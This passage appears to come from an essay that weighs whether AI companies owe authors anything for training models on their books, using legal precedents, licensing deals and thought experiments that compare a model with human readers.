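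Authors sometimes have the right to control a use of their work that nobody foresaw. Lew Wallace published *Ben-Hur* in 1880, before cinema existed, and in 1911 the US Supreme Court held that a company could not film it without permission. A film tells the novel's story to an audience, which a review mostly doesn't do. So authors may also have a right to control training, even though nobody expected it, depending on whether training is more like filming a book or studying it.

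Search engines and scholars also profit from reading on a large scale. A professor may read 500 novels, publish a book about them and win a promotion, without paying the novelists anything beyond the price of the books. A search engine copies and earns far more. Both usually name the works they use and may send readers to them, but a chatbot writing a new thriller does not. Authors may therefore get less in return from training, though people don't generally regard the professor's footnotes as payment for permission to learn.

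#### A fair return

The blog Copyhype asks why authors should be the only suppliers who go unpaid, when AI companies pay their engineers, chip makers and power companies. But engineers and power companies can withhold what they sell, and nobody doubts that they own it. Whether authors own the use of a book for training is in dispute. Craig calls it a fallacy to infer from a thing's value that somebody must have a property right in it.

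A right to be paid for the use of a work usually includes a right to refuse that use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that control over training data lets established companies keep out new ones. It cites Ross Intelligence, which tried to license Westlaw's material before turning to a contractor. This objection has more force against a large publisher or database owner than against a single novelist, whose refusal would hardly affect a model.

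Payment might not reach the people who wrote the books either. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) notes that many authors have transferred their copyright to publishers, who may owe them nothing extra for a licence. When HarperCollins arranged a training deal with a technology company, it offered authors a single, non-negotiable payment of $2,500, according to *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025). That equals the royalties on about 1,850 new books at $1.35 a copy. An author whose novel sells only second-hand would get a good deal more from such a payment than if the company were treated like a reader, because second-hand sales generally pay no royalties.

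Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, propose "learnright", a new right for copyright holders over AI training. Because the right would be new, its supporters don't have to show that authors already control this use. Lawmakers could create it because it seemed fair or because it kept people writing, without restricting human readers. They would have to justify it by its results, just as the company has to justify its freedom to train by results if that freedom rests on public benefit.

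### Changing one thing at a time

The company differs from a reader in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference makes people feel that the company owes more. Comparing pairs of cases that share most of their facts can help.

#### A reader with perfect recall

Two people each buy the same paperback for $6. One forgets the wording within a minute, and the other remembers every sentence for life. Few people would say the second reader owes the author more, so retaining a book's wording doesn't seem wrong in itself.

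Brauneis asks what would happen if everybody had a perfect memory. Someone could then leaf through a novel in a shop and never need to buy it. He thinks copyright in that world would be quite different and might restrict private viewing. So one person's perfect memory is harmless partly because it is rare. This suggests that people's easy acceptance of a single gifted reader is poor evidence about a system that millions use, though it doesn't show that a model which has memorised a novel wrongs its author.

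#### A firm with a thousand readers

A publisher hires 1,000 people to read the novel and write competing thrillers, which the publisher will own. It buys one paperback and passes it around. If each person takes seven hours and they read in shifts day and night, they all finish in about 292 days. The novelist receives nothing and has no obvious grounds for complaint.

The publisher's case adds only organisation and profit to that of a single aspiring novelist. A firm may pay for learning, direct it and own what comes out, so objecting that the AI company is a business isn't enough. The publisher differs from the AI company because people with minds of their own do its reading. They can quit and use what they have learned to write for themselves, while the AI company owns the model's weights outright and can copy them.

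Whether that matters depends on why the publisher's conduct is acceptable. If it's acceptable because the publisher's employees are free to learn, the AI company can't make the same claim, because it has replaced the employees with a model file. If it's acceptable because authors have no claim over what others learn, the AI company's conduct may be acceptable too, except for its copying, which the publisher didn't need to do.

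#### One book, one owner

An aspiring novelist might scan a paperback, train a small model on it at home and use the model to comment on drafts, without ever sharing the scan or the model. Unlike someone who only reads the book, this novelist has made a copy and trained a model, but most people would find that harmless. An AI company does the same with millions of books and serves millions of customers. This suggests that neither copying nor machine learning is wrong in itself, and that the objection must be to what the company does on a large scale.

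However, a model trained only on the 100,000 words of one novel would learn very little English, let alone how to comment on a draft. To get anything useful, the novelist would have to start with a model that somebody had already trained on a vast amount of other text. The private model seems innocent partly because the case leaves out that earlier training.
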